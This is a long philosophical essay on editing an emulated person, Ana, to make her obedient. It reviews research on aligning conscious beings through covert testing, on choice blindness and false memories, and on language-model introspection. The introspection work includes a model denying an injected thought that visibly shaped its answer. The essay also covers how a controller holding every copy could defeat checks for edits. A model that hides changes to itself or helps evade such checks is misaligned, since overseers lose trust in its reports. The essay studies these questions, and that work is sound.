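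A person could also pretend to be loyal. If Ana knows the company will edit her again when she refuses an order, she has a reason to seem loyal whatever she feels, and many people have practice at hiding their feelings from an employer. The company would have to find out why she obeys as well as whether she does. More tests would help, but no set of tests could cover every situation where her loyalty might matter.

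### How precise does obedience have to be?

The AI researcher Katja Grace has questioned Bostrom's proposal to adjust an emulation's motives with simulated drugs. Designers of artificial systems worry about subtle errors, such as an idea of human happiness that is nearly right but leads to terrible results in unusual situations. Grace doubts that a drug could correct such an error. She argues that if we had drugs that precise by the time anyone built human-level AI, we would very likely also know a great deal about specifying values, and alignment would no longer be much of a problem.

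By trial and error, the company might find a precise edit without understanding Ana's brain, but it would still have to specify what it wants. It would need a test to distinguish that edit from one that was almost right. To write the test, it would have to decide what Ana should do when the board dismisses the director, and in every other case it cared about.

A better answer is that many controllers don't need precision. Bostrom was looking for goals that would be safe in a very capable mind. A company that needs Ana to translate until six o'clock can accept a crude edit if it makes her agreeable and leaves her skills intact. The board is unlikely to dismiss the director before then, and the company can start again from the same saved state the next day.

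Imperfect obedience becomes a bigger problem as the number of copies grows. Suppose a copy seriously disobeys once in 10,000 days of work. A company with one copy would expect this about once in 27 years, but a company with a million copies would expect it about 100 times a day. Copies with the same edit also have the same weaknesses, so they might fail at the same time. Emulated guards might obey a government perfectly for years and then all disobey on the day of a coup, when two people both claim to be president. A controller who wants emulations to keep it in power therefore comes closest to facing the full alignment problem.

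### The cost to the person being aligned

Making obedience that reliable would take extensive testing, perhaps on conscious beings. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that aligning a being whose interests matter morally is likely to involve mistreating it. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds by combining scans of thousands of volunteers. The company secretly stages opportunities for her to harm humanity. When she chooses wrongly, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. It makes her afraid when she has unwanted thoughts, and averse to reflecting on her own values. It tests her copies for about 10 billion subjective years before releasing her without restrictions.

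Bradley and Saad identify ten ways the company plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many of her copies and makes her suffer. It also deceives, brainwashes, watches, exploits and confines her, limits her abilities and denies her any political voice. They add that there may be other harms, including some humans cannot imagine because her mind has become so unlike ours. Several of these wrongs are hard to remove without making the alignment less reliable. For example, if the company stopped deceiving Emma about when it was testing her, it would learn less about how she behaves when she thinks the situation is real.

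Bradley and Saad consider two defences. The first is that the company could give Emma enough pleasure to make up for the harm. But someone who punches a colleague still wrongs her, even if he once helped her get a pay rise, and pleasure for the final Emma does nothing for the copies that the company deleted. The second is that less scrupulous rivals would otherwise get there first. Bradley and Saad reply that if every company reasons this way, their fears help to create the race. Their argument doesn't require certainty that Emma is conscious. Because so many copies and so much time are involved, they think even a 1% chance that her interests matter as much as a human's would be enough to require a justification.

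They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such beings until someone finds an ethical way to do it. They do not claim that finding one is impossible, or that Emma's story is a prediction. Some of that story would not apply to Ana, who is a copy of one working mind and would not go through the millions of years of confusion that Emma endures while her makers get her brain to function. But Ana's company cannot claim, as Emma's makers can, to be protecting humanity from a powerful being with the wrong goals, because Ana threatens nobody and wants only what the company promised her.

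## Could an edited person, or anyone else, tell that an edit had been made?

If the company edited Ana to be devoted to her director, she might think she had come to like him. People often miss changes of this kind. Psychologists have swapped choices people made moments earlier, or reversed opinions they had just written down, and many of the subjects didn't notice. Suggestion alone can give some people memories of events that never happened.

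### Defending a choice you didn't make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. For three of the pairs, he used a card trick to hand over the other face. People noticed straight away in 46 of the 354 trials with a swap (13%). Even counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something, the figure was no more than 26%. People noticed slightly more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces looked less alike.

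People explained these choices with as much detail, emotion and confidence as their real ones. Some mentioned a feature that only the wrong face had. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tested whether people would notice changes to their recorded moral views, which they might guard more carefully than their taste in strangers' faces. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements from 1 to 9. When the participants turned the page, a slip of paper bearing some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions above the same ratings. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that they should be permitted to.

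Each person then discussed two reversed answers. People corrected 44% of the reversals when the statements were general principles and 50% when they concerned current issues. However, 69% of the participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had first said. People who had given extreme ratings were more likely to notice a reversal but still missed almost a third of them. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else.

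The share of altered answers that people correct varies a lot between studies. In *Depolarizing American voters*, people corrected 12% of altered political answers in one experiment and 41% in another, perhaps because the second procedure made a mistake seem more plausible. *Self-delivered misinformation* reports that people corrected 61% of altered answers, although 72% of participants missed at least one of three.

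All these experiments, at least at first, changed only the record of an attitude. A participant who asked himself what he thought about surveillance could still compare his answer with the page. Ana would have less evidence of the change, because the edit would have replaced her old attitude. But she would live with her devotion for months, whereas the people in the park discussed their answers for only a few minutes, with little at stake. Over those months she might notice how badly her devotion fits her memory of a broken promise.

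The invented reasons matter more here than the exact rates. If someone asked Ana why she trusts the director, she could probably think of a reason, but her answer would be poor evidence that the trust had developed naturally. She might also make the opposite mistake and disown a feeling that nobody had edited. In *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024), people rejected the outcome they wanted, with great confidence, when they had reached it through a wrong movement.

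### Memories that come from suggestion

In the usual experiment on false memories, researchers ask a relative about a participant's childhood. They then describe some real events to the participant along with an invented one, such as getting lost in a shopping centre, and encourage him over several interviews to remember them all. Because studies had defined a false memory in different ways, *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies* (Scoboria, Wade and colleagues, 2016) applied a single coding system to 423 reports. About 30% of participants had formed a false memory, and another 23% had accepted the invented event to some degree. The false memory rate was 46% when researchers used details from the participant's own life, asked him to imagine the event and did not show him a photograph of it.

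Shaw and Porter reported a much higher rate in 2015, when 70% of their participants seemed to remember an invented crime. Critics disputed the figure, partly because it was so far above the others. *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought* (2025) goes further and argues that completely false memories are not easy to implant. That is a fair reading of the same evidence, since most people formed no false memory even though their family seemed to confirm the story. But more than half showed some sign of accepting the invented event.

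Suggestion also leaves traces. Someone who begins to doubt a childhood memory may recall the interviews in which it first came up, and can ask relatives about it. A controller who wrote a memory directly, as experimenters have begun to do in mice, would leave Ana no such interviews to recall.

### Asking a language model whether something has changed

Nobody can yet ask an edited person whether they notice the edit, but researchers have asked language models. The best-known experiments come from the AI company Anthropic, which first released them in 2025. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) isolated a model's pattern of internal activity for a word, such as "dust", by recording its activity when he asked about that word and subtracting its average activity for other words. He told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into it and asked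 whether it detected one. On some trials, he added the word's pattern to the model's activity as it answered. To succeed, the model had to report an injection before it mentioned the word, and then name the word correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models he tested, succeeded about 20% of the time with the most favourable settings. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though that many trials can't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Weak injections usually had no effect on its answers, and very strong ones made them incoherent. Sometimes the model denied detecting anything even though the injected word plainly affected its reply. When the word was "ocean", it answered that it had found no injected thought and that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed".

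Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable and warns that the experimental setting is unnatural and that a model may invent details about what an injection is like. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected one. That prompt is closer to Ana's situation, because a company that edited her in secret would not warn her to look for an edit.

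Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But if he had also injected the pattern for "bread" into its earlier activity, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason. A controller might deceive Ana in the same way by changing both what she does and her sense of having meant to do it.

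### Later tests of the same ability

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layer, one model reported an injection in 54% of its usable answers and the other in 32%, with no false alarms in 80 control trials. However, neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Three-quarters of one model's wrong guesses were "apple". They conclude that the models can detect that something is odd without identifying what it is.

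Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt even that the models were detecting an injection. They added trials in which they changed nothing inside the model but told it that it was obsessed with some topic. Two models that had seemed to detect real injections often reported these instructions as injections too, and could not reliably tell the two apart when given both options. In smaller models, the apparent success may come from a general push towards answering "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that injections had this effect on a small model, and *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found the same effect when the question was whether the moon is made of green cheese. *Detecting the Disturbance* also found that the model could pick out which of ten sentences the researchers had altered, so some real information about the change was available to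 it.

Models may be able to report more than they normally do. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), removing the internal pattern that makes one model refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a model that almost always denied earlier injections detected 39.9% of them after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Conversely, a controller could presumably make an emulated person less inclined to look for edits.

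Injections are temporary, but an edit to Ana would change what her brain stores. Extra training also makes lasting changes, and *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe habits they had acquired this way. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), however, argues that most of what models say about themselves is generic. Even if Ana could accurately describe her devotion to the director, she might not know that anyone had caused it.

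If she said she noticed nothing, that would therefore be only weak evidence that she hadn't been edited. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company edited her, and that she detects edits as well as Claude Opus 4.1 did at its best, which was 20% of the time with no false alarms. Her saying she notices nothing would lower the chance that she has been edited only to 44%.

### Reading the change from outside

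An examiner with access to Ana's brain activity might be better than Ana at detecting an edit. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, injected a pattern associated with pain into open models and asked them what had changed. One model never named pain in 2,880 trials with an injection. But given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs at least 80% of the time under the pain pattern, compared with at most 29% under a pattern for sadness. A simple classifier that read the model's activity told the two patterns apart with 98% to 100% accuracy.

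Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found a similar gap early in one model's training. A classifier was right 98.3% of the time about which of nine sentences the researchers had altered, while the model's own answers were no better than chance. By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% of the time when the researchers made the change at a later layer.

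Both classifiers had to learn from examples the researchers had already labelled. To build one for Ana, an examiner would need recordings of her with and without the kind of edit in question. The company that made the edit would have plenty of these, but an outsider probably would not.

### Comparing Ana with her earlier self

An examiner who had a state saved before the suspected edit could compare it with Ana as she is now. For a language model that has stopped learning, this is easy. Subtracting the old parameters from the new ones leaves only the edit. Ana's brain changes all the time, though. If s₀ is the saved state and s₁ the present one, then roughly

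s₁ − s₀ = L + E,

where L is everything that experience has changed and E is the edit. The examiner sees only the total. After a year of work, L might include changes to a vast number of synapses, so finding a difference would show only that she had been alive. An unusually abrupt change might look suspicious, but a controller could spread an edit out or choose one that resembled ordinary learning.

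Replaying her life would be a stricter test. An emulation's next state depends only on its present state, its inputs and any random numbers the program uses. With a complete log of the inputs and random numbers, the examiner could restart Ana from s₀, replay the year and see whether she ended in s₁. If she did not, something outside the log had changed her. The program would have to repeat its calculations exactly, since tiny rounding differences would grow in a chaotic brain. If emulations are conscious, the test would also make another conscious person live through the whole year.

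It would be easier to question an unedited branch. The examiner could start one from the saved state, tell her what had happened since and ask whether she could imagine becoming devoted to the director. She would know Ana's character better than any outsider, but people are poor at predicting how a year will change them. A better test would be to run many unedited branches through a similar year. If a third of them also grew fond of the director, Ana's devotion would need no special explanation, but if none of a thousand did, her devotion would look very suspicious.

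The examiner could also look for memories that conflict with other evidence. Ana might insist that nobody promised to release her, even though the promise is in the contract and her letters, and her sister remembers it. Editing one fact in a language model often leaves the facts that follow from it unchanged. An edited person might similarly forget the promise but still count the weeks until it falls due. People misremember things without any editing, so one conflict would be weak evidence of an edit. A series of conflicts that all favoured the company would be harder to explain as ordinary forgetting.

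### When one party holds every copy

Each of these checks relies on something the controller has not altered. A company that holds all the copies can make the same edit to the saved state, so that the comparison shows no difference and the "unedited" branch shares Ana's devotion. It can rewrite the log before a replay. It can show the examiner a clean branch and keep the edited one at work. If Ana's letters and her calls to her sister pass through the company's computers, it can forge them. It could also run the examiner's tests in advance on thousands of edited copies and keep an edit that passes them all.

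A copy of the saved state in someone else's hands would make this much harder. So would a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single number in it. If the company had published the fingerprint of Ana's saved state on the day she was saved, it could not later substitute another state without anyone noticing. But the fingerprint would not show that she was unedited on that day. If the company had altered her between the scan and the first saved state, there would be no earlier version to compare it with, because scanning destroys the brain.

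## Does an edited mind remain the same person?

If the company admits that it edited Ana, her sister might ask whether she is talking to a changed Ana or to somebody else.

"The same person" can mean someone exactly alike or one and the same individual. Two branches that the company starts from one saved state are exactly alike, but they are two individuals. A woman who finds religion at forty is still the same individual, though she has changed. Theories of personal identity are about being the same individual, which philosophers call numerical identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates this from how someone defines herself, which can change during her life.

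The theories disagree most clearly when applied to the same few edits. Suppose the company could do any of the following to Ana:

1. erase one year of her memories, including her negotiations over the contract;
2. reverse her political loyalty, so that she becomes devoted to the party she has always opposed;
3. replace all her values, meaning what she loves, wants and thinks right, while leaving every memory in place.

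### Locke's memory view

John Locke argued in the 1690s that a person is a being that can think of itself as the same self at different times, and that someone is the same person as far back as her consciousness of her past extends. In his best-known example, a prince's soul enters a cobbler's body, bringing the prince's consciousness of his past life. Locke thought the result would be the same person as the prince, despite having the cobbler's body.

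On this view, the second and third edits leave Ana the same person, because she remembers everything. The first edit erased a year of her memories. Locke accepted that someone who permanently loses the memory of part of her past is the same human being who lived through it, but not the same person. The company made its promise to Ana during the erased year, so it could claim that the person it promised no longer exists.

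Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher, showed in 1785 that Locke's memory test for personal identity contradicts itself. He imagined a boy who is flogged at school for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and becomes a general late in life. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But by the same test the general is not the boy, because he remembers nothing of the boy's life.

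Locke's defenders can avoid the contradiction by counting chains of memory as well as direct memories. The general is then the same person as the boy because he remembers being the officer, who remembered being the boy. Such a chain also links Ana to the woman who negotiated the contract, since both remember the same earlier life.

### Parfit's connections and chains

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit extended the idea of chains beyond memory. A direct connection can be a memory, an intention that someone later acts on, or a belief, desire or trait that persists. Psychological connectedness means having such connections, and it comes in degrees. Psychological continuity, in the definition Shulman quotes, is "the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness". As a rough threshold, Parfit counted connectedness as strong if the number of connections that hold over a day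 is at least half the number that hold over a day for nearly every actual person.

Ana easily passes this test after losing a year of memories or changing her politics. The third edit is harder to judge because the definition doesn't specify how much each connection counts. If each memory counts as one connection, she keeps most of them and passes. If her love for her sister counts for more than her memory of a bus timetable, she may fail.

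Gradual edits expose a different problem. Suppose the company makes one edit a day for ten days, and each leaves 90% of Ana's connections intact. If every edit affects a random tenth of whatever is there, the share of her original connections that survives n edits is

0.9ⁿ.

Each daily edit leaves Ana with 90% of the previous day's psychological connections, so she keeps about 53% of the original ones after six edits, 48% after seven and 35% after ten. Each day's Ana is strongly connected to the previous day's, because 90% is well above Parfit's threshold of half. This chain makes the last Ana psychologically continuous with the first, but the two are not strongly connected, because they share only 35% of their connections directly.

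If the company replaced a different tenth of the original connections each day, every step would still preserve 90%, but after ten days none of the originals would be left. Making the earlier change in one operation, leaving the same 35%, would break the chain. If continuity is enough for survival, Ana survives the slow procedure but not the fast one, even though both produce exactly the same mind. A company could then avoid the charge of having destroyed her by making the change gradually.

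Parfit thought connectedness mattered more than continuity, and that view gives the better answer in Ana's case. But ordinary life also reduces connectedness. Someone who lost 3% of her connections each year (an invented rate) would have about 34% of them left after 35 years, and few people would say that someone else had replaced her. So low connectedness doesn't by itself show that something terrible has happened.

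Parfit also imagined a range of operations, the combined spectrum. At one end, surgeons leave him alone. Further along, they replace more and more of his cells with cells that make him more like Greta Garbo, physically and mentally, until at the far end only a replica of her remains. Although the person at the near end is Parfit and the one at the far end is not, it is hard to believe that replacing one particular cell makes the difference. He concluded that in the middle cases the question "Will it be me?" has no answer, and that someone who knew how many connections would remain would know everything that matters.

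An emulation would bring this thought experiment closer to reality. The company could replace Ana's parameters a few at a time with those of another emulated translator, Marta. Many of the mixtures might not work, because two brains don't match synapse by synapse, but the two ends of the spectrum, Ana and Marta, would be ordinary files.

### A life story

Marya Schechtman thinks theories like Parfit's leave out something people care about. In *The Constitution of Selves* (1996), she argues that actions, experiences and traits are a person's own when they fit into the story by which that person understands their life. They need not write the story down, but they should be able to explain parts of it when asked, and it has to agree broadly with the facts.

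A missing year leaves a gap in Ana's story, which she could partly fill by asking her sister. If the company filled it with an invented year, her story would no longer fit the facts. After the political edit, Ana would need to explain her new loyalty, and the choice blindness experiments showed that people are good at inventing explanations. She might say, falsely, that a speech had changed her mind, and then the loyalty would not properly belong to her life. If she knew the truth, however, she could describe the edit as something the company did to her, as people do with an injury, and decide what to make of it. On this view, whether a loyalty is Ana's own may depend partly on whether anyone has told her where it came from.

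The third edit does the most damage. Schechtman argued in a later paper that remembering one's past is not enough, and that a person also needs some sympathy with her past feelings and reasons. Ana would remember sitting up all night with her sister in hospital and have no idea why she had bothered. The sympathy requirement captures what is disturbing about the edit better than a count of memories does. But Schechtman distinguishes what makes a trait someone's own from whether that person still exists, and her theory is more convincing on the first question.

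### Bodies, brains and computers

Other philosophers think personal identity depends on the body or brain rather than on psychology. Animalists such as Eric Olson hold that each of us is a human animal, which survives as long as its biological life continues. Jeff McMahan instead ties survival to the parts of the brain that make consciousness possible. *Physical Continuity, Self and the Future* (2013) credits him with reviving the belief that physical continuity is part of what makes it reasonable to care about one's own future, but argues against that belief.

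Both theories imply that all three edits would leave a living woman the same person. They also imply that the original Ana died when scanning destroyed her brain and that the emulation the company runs has never been her, so no edit to it can affect her survival. But the emulation may still be somebody, and if so, she would want to know whether she will survive tomorrow's edit.

The nearest equivalent of a body is the computer. If Ana had to stay on the same hardware to survive, the company could replace all her values without ending her, but moving her file to a newer machine would kill her. That is hard to believe, since she would notice nothing and continue mid-sentence. Treating the program's uninterrupted running as her body is hardly more plausible, because a one-second pause would then kill her.

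| Theory | One year erased | Political loyalty reversed | All values replaced, memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke | Not the person who lived that year | Same person | Same person |
| Parfit | Continuous, and nearly as connected as before | Continuous, and nearly as connected as before | Depends on how much values count |
| Schechtman | A gap in her story | Her own only if she can explain it truthfully | She loses touch with her past |
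| Body or brain | Never the original Ana | Never the original Ana | Never the original Ana |

### Williams's captive

The best argument that survival does not depend on psychology comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams (1970), in *The Self and the Future*. A man who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this warning, which is no comfort. Then he says you will have forgotten everything else too. You are still afraid, because you can imagine waking from an accident in agony with no memory. Finally, he says that memories copied from another living person's brain will make you believe that person's past is your own. Williams thinks it would be reasonable to remain afraid throughout.

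He then sets out the changes as a series. Each of them happens to a person called A, whom the experimenter afterwards tortures.

1. A loses all his memories.
2. His character changes as well.
3. He acquires a new character and invented memories.
4. The new character and memories match those of a real person, B.
5. The experimenter copies them from B's brain, leaving B as he was.
6. The experimenter also gives B the character and memories that A used to have.

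A clearly has reason to fear the torture in the first case, and no later step seems to remove it. Yet the sixth case, described from outside, looks like an exchange of bodies. Earlier in the paper, Williams imagines asking A and B beforehand which of the resulting people should get $100,000 and which should be tortured. How they complain or congratulate themselves afterwards strongly suggests that they have swapped bodies. If so, A should fear for B's body and not for his own. But the only difference between the fifth case and the sixth is something that happens to B. Williams admits that he does not know which choice would be wise.

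Williams uses pain in his argument because torture is equally nasty whatever a person believes or values, whereas most fears depend on what the person is like. For example, someone terrified of heights who learns that she will be on a mountain tomorrow, cured of her fear, no longer has the same reason to dread it. Similarly, if the company tells Ana that after an edit she will translate sixteen hours a day and enjoy it, she has much less reason to dread the tedium. If it tells her that the work will hurt, she still has reason to fear it. She can also dread the edit itself. As Williams says, many people find the thought of contented madness appalling, although they know they would be content.

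However, the series is less convincing when it is run on an emulation. In the fifth case, B's character and memories go into A's living brain, whereas the software version ends with the company overwriting Ana's file with a copy of Marta's. If somebody then hurts Marta, hardly anyone would say that Ana should have feared that pain because it happens on her old computer. Ana's reason for fear must therefore disappear somewhere in the series, and it would be strange if changing a single synapse removed it. This favours Parfit's view that survival can fade by degrees.

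Williams's objection to degrees of identity still has force. People can cope with uncertainty about the future. If one of five prisoners is going to be hurt, each can fear that it will be him and hope that it won't. But if there is no fact about whether the person in pain will be me, I can't picture the pain as mine or as someone else's without assuming an answer. Nor can I expect a pain that is half mine. Parfit's followers have to accept that our emotions fit such cases badly, which may be true, since nobody has ever had to face one.

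### What most people think

In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked 148 Americans about such changes. Participants read about Jim, who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Different groups read that he had then lost different abilities. Everyone rated the claim that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

| What Jim lost | Average rating |
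|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| All his memories from before the accident | 3.7 |
| All his desires | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

Only the loss of conscience took the average past the neutral point of 4. In a second experiment, 209 people judged how much a pill would change someone if it removed a single trait. Ratings averaged 61% for moral traits, 52% for personality traits and 39% for memories. The content of a memory made a large difference. Losing cherished memories of time with one's parents scored 53%, compared with 22% for memories of commuting. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, compared with 19% for celebrities. By this measure, losing her memories of a year of translating might hardly change Ana, unless she and her sister also made up after a long quarrel that year.

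Strohminger and Nichols (2015) surveyed 248 people, mostly spouses, who knew someone with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia (which often damages moral behaviour) or a disease that mainly affects movement. They asked, among other things, whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger. Moral change was by far the best predictor of the answers, and memory loss had no measurable effect. Among the Alzheimer's patients alone, the estimated effect of memory loss was larger, though still not statistically significant. The same person judged both the patient's morals and identity, so a wife who felt she had lost her husband may have rated him more harshly on everything.

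The 2015 study's list of moral traits included loyalty and obedience, but it concerned how loyal a patient was, not whom the patient was loyal to. An edit that moved Ana's loyalty from her sister to the director might leave her as loyal as before, and neither study shows how people would judge such a change.

Kevin Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, found that the direction of a change also affects whether people judge someone to be the same person. Gage was a nineteenth-century railway worker whose character reportedly worsened after an iron rod went through his head. Tobia gave about 70 people a version of the story in which a kind man becomes cruel, and a similar number a version in which a cruel man becomes kind. On a scale from 1 (the same person) to 7 (a different person), the man who became cruel averaged 3.26 and the man who became kind averaged 2.61.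 The difference is modest, and both groups leaned towards "the same person". A second experiment, based on Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman who fears losing his ideals, had a similar result.

### Why opinion doesn't settle it

People in these studies may not have been thinking about numerical identity. Someone who says "he's not the man I married" usually means that her husband has changed, not that he no longer exists. Starmans and Bloom (2018), in *Nothing Personal*, argue that many of the experiments fail to separate being the same person from being similar. De Freitas (2018) and his co-authors replied that the simplest reading of all the findings is that people really do think moral goodness defines a person. The critics now seem to have the stronger case. *One but not the same* reports two further studies, with methods fixed in advance, that support them. It recommends looking at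 how people use names and descriptions for someone before and after a change, instead of asking them to take sides in an imaginary philosophical debate.

Even clear answers would only show what people believe. According to Tobia, if the direction of a change has nothing to do with identity, his results are a reason to distrust intuitions about such cases, including those philosophers rely on. If direction does matter, he says, then whether someone survives depends partly on whether she has become better or worse. That would be odd in the case of Ana's political edit. Supporters of her new party would see an improvement and her old friends a corruption, so they might disagree about whether she still exists while agreeing on every fact about her brain.

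A controller could also manipulate these judgments. *Neuroethics Symposium on Tobia's "Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics"* mentions Jennifer Rowe's suggestion that people might be more willing to accept the new Gage as the old one if he consciously embraced his changes. If Rowe is right, an edit that also made Ana pleased with the result would make her seem more like herself.

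### Does a saved copy help?

The company might keep a saved state of Ana from before the edit and claim that it has therefore not destroyed anybody. Some philosophers hold that a person continues as whichever later candidate is closest to her, provided no other is equally close. On that view, the edited Ana might be Ana while the saved state stays on disk, and stop being Ana when someone runs it. *Is personal identity intransitive?* found that most participants reasoned in much this way, identifying with only one of two candidates and switching to whichever had the stronger claim.

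But the edited Ana would feel nothing when the other one woke up. Williams's point about the fifth and sixth cases applies here, since it is hard to see how something that happens to someone else could decide whether I survive. Parfit would say that the saved state does not change how the edited Ana is related to her past. It adds a second possible future, much more closely connected to Ana as she was before the edit.

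That future is worth something only if someone runs the file, because Ana gets no more life from a saved state that the company never restarts. Restarting it could also do harm. If the edited Ana has become a different person, the company might delete her to make room for the original, and giving Ana back to her sister would then mean killing someone who had done nothing wrong.

### Does the wrong depend on identity?

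The Ana who exists before the edit has a complaint on any of these theories. If she survives it, the company has altered her against her will, and if she does not, it has ended her life and put somebody else to work in her place. An edit can also wrong her without threatening her identity. Deleting her memory of the promise would leave nearly all of her intact, but it would cheat her as surely as shredding her only copy of the contract.

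Identity does affect how serious the wrong is, since killing someone is usually worse than changing her. It also affects what the company owes afterwards. If the edited Ana is the same person, the company still has to release her at the end of the year. If she is someone new, releasing her does not keep its promise to Ana, although the company would owe the new person something for having made her to serve it.

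A court could decide an edited person's legal rights and duties before philosophers agree on whether she is the same person. Tobia notes that someone could hold that a changed person is no longer numerically the same but still owns the same house and owes the same taxes. Williams likewise thought that lawyers can reasonably settle who owns something after a confusing series of changes, because somebody has to own it. A legal rule could give the edited Ana every right the company promised to the unedited Ana, but in Williams's view no rule could settle whether Ana should be afraid the night before the edit.

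## If the edited person obeys willingly, have they still been coerced or wronged?

Ana starts work gladly the morning after the edit. The company has made her love serving the director, so it no longer has to threaten her, and she would refuse if her sister offered to get her out. The company could cite her willingness as proof that it doesn't coerce anyone.

### A threat leaves the chooser alone

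Most recent work on coercion starts from a 1969 paper by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In the simplified version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, P coerces Q into not doing A when:

1. P wants to stop Q from choosing A;
2. P makes some claim to Q;
3. according to the claim, P will respond to A in a way that makes it a worse choice for Q than holding back;
4. Q believes it;
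5. Q doesn't do A;
6. Q holds back partly to make that response less likely.

Let A be leaving the company. If the company threatens to delete Ana for leaving and she stays out of fear, all six conditions hold. After the edit she also stays, but nobody has told her anything and she isn't staying to avoid anything. The edit works by changing her, rather than by giving her a consequence of leaving to weigh.

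Even if the edited person hasn't been coerced, it doesn't follow that she is free. Nozick thought people could be unfree without being coerced. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his paper, gives his example of a man who doesn't know that the police would catch him if he robbed a bank. The man is not free to rob it, though nobody has coerced him.

Earlier writers mostly tied coercion to force, and according to Kiener's *Coercion*, many people still count force as one of its two types. J. R. Lucas wrote in 1966 that someone uses force on a man when something happens in his surroundings or his "private experience" that he doesn't want and can't prevent, however hard he tries. That describes the edit itself very well, but not the months of work afterwards, because Ana has stopped trying to prevent anything.

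*The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010) offers an alternative to Nozick's focus on pressure. In Kiener's summary, Anderson thinks one person coerces another by using a large difference in power to restrict or alter what the other can do. A company that can set every number in Ana's brain would presumably count as coercing her, whether she minds or not.

The disagreement is partly about whether "coercion" describes what a victim goes through or what a coercer does. If Nozick's narrower use is right, controlling Ana by editing her is not coercion. It could still be wrong, just as poisoning someone is wrong without being coercion.

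### Coercing Ana into the edit

The company could also coerce Ana into accepting the edit. "Agree, or we delete you" is an ordinary threat, and the company would still have got her agreement by threatening her, even if she enjoys her work later.

The case is less obvious once the company has broken its promise and kept her working with no end in sight. It now proposes an edit that would make her enjoy the work, and says that if she refuses, things will go on as before. Refusing would leave her no worse off than she already expects to be, so the proposal looks like an offer.

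Nozick discussed a similar case in which an owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with the usual course of events, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat the slave. Nozick proposed using whichever comparison the recipient would prefer. The slave would prefer the second, so the proposal is a threat. Ana would surely prefer to compare the company's proposal with a world in which the company had kept its word.

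David Zimmerman reached a similar result without asking what anyone is owed. He thought an offer can coerce if the person making it also prevents the recipient from getting something better. An employer who offers starvation wages on an island coerces the workers if he also stops them from building boats to leave. Ana's company is in a similar position because it controls the only computer she runs on.

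### Does she endorse what she wants?

In a 1971 paper, Harry Frankfurt argued that persons are distinctive because they care which of their desires move them. He compared three drug addicts. One takes the drug and has no view about his craving. Another hates the craving and feels overpowered by it. The third, willing addict is glad to have it and, according to *Frankfurt's Theory*, would do whatever it took to get it back if it faded. Frankfurt thought that the willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would make him take the drug even if he wanted to resist it. But Frankfurt also thought that this addict takes the drug of his own free will and is responsible for taking it.

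A clumsy edit would make Ana like the second addict, hurrying to please the director and despising herself for it. A thorough edit would also make her glad of her devotion, like the third addict, and by Frankfurt's standard she would then serve of her own free will. By that standard, she is therefore unfree only if the edit is incomplete.

The philosopher Taylor Cyr describes a popular objection to Frankfurt, that brainwashers could give a victim the arrangement of desires that his account requires. Frankfurt accepted the consequence, writing in 2002 that someone who acts from a character supplied by a manipulator is responsible for those acts, because circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. We hold people responsible for what they do even though nobody chooses the psychology they start with.

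This is a good reply to the question of whether Ana is to blame for something she does. It is a weaker reply to her complaint about the edit, because she had her own values for thirty years before the company removed the ones it found inconvenient.

### Ann, Beth and the dean

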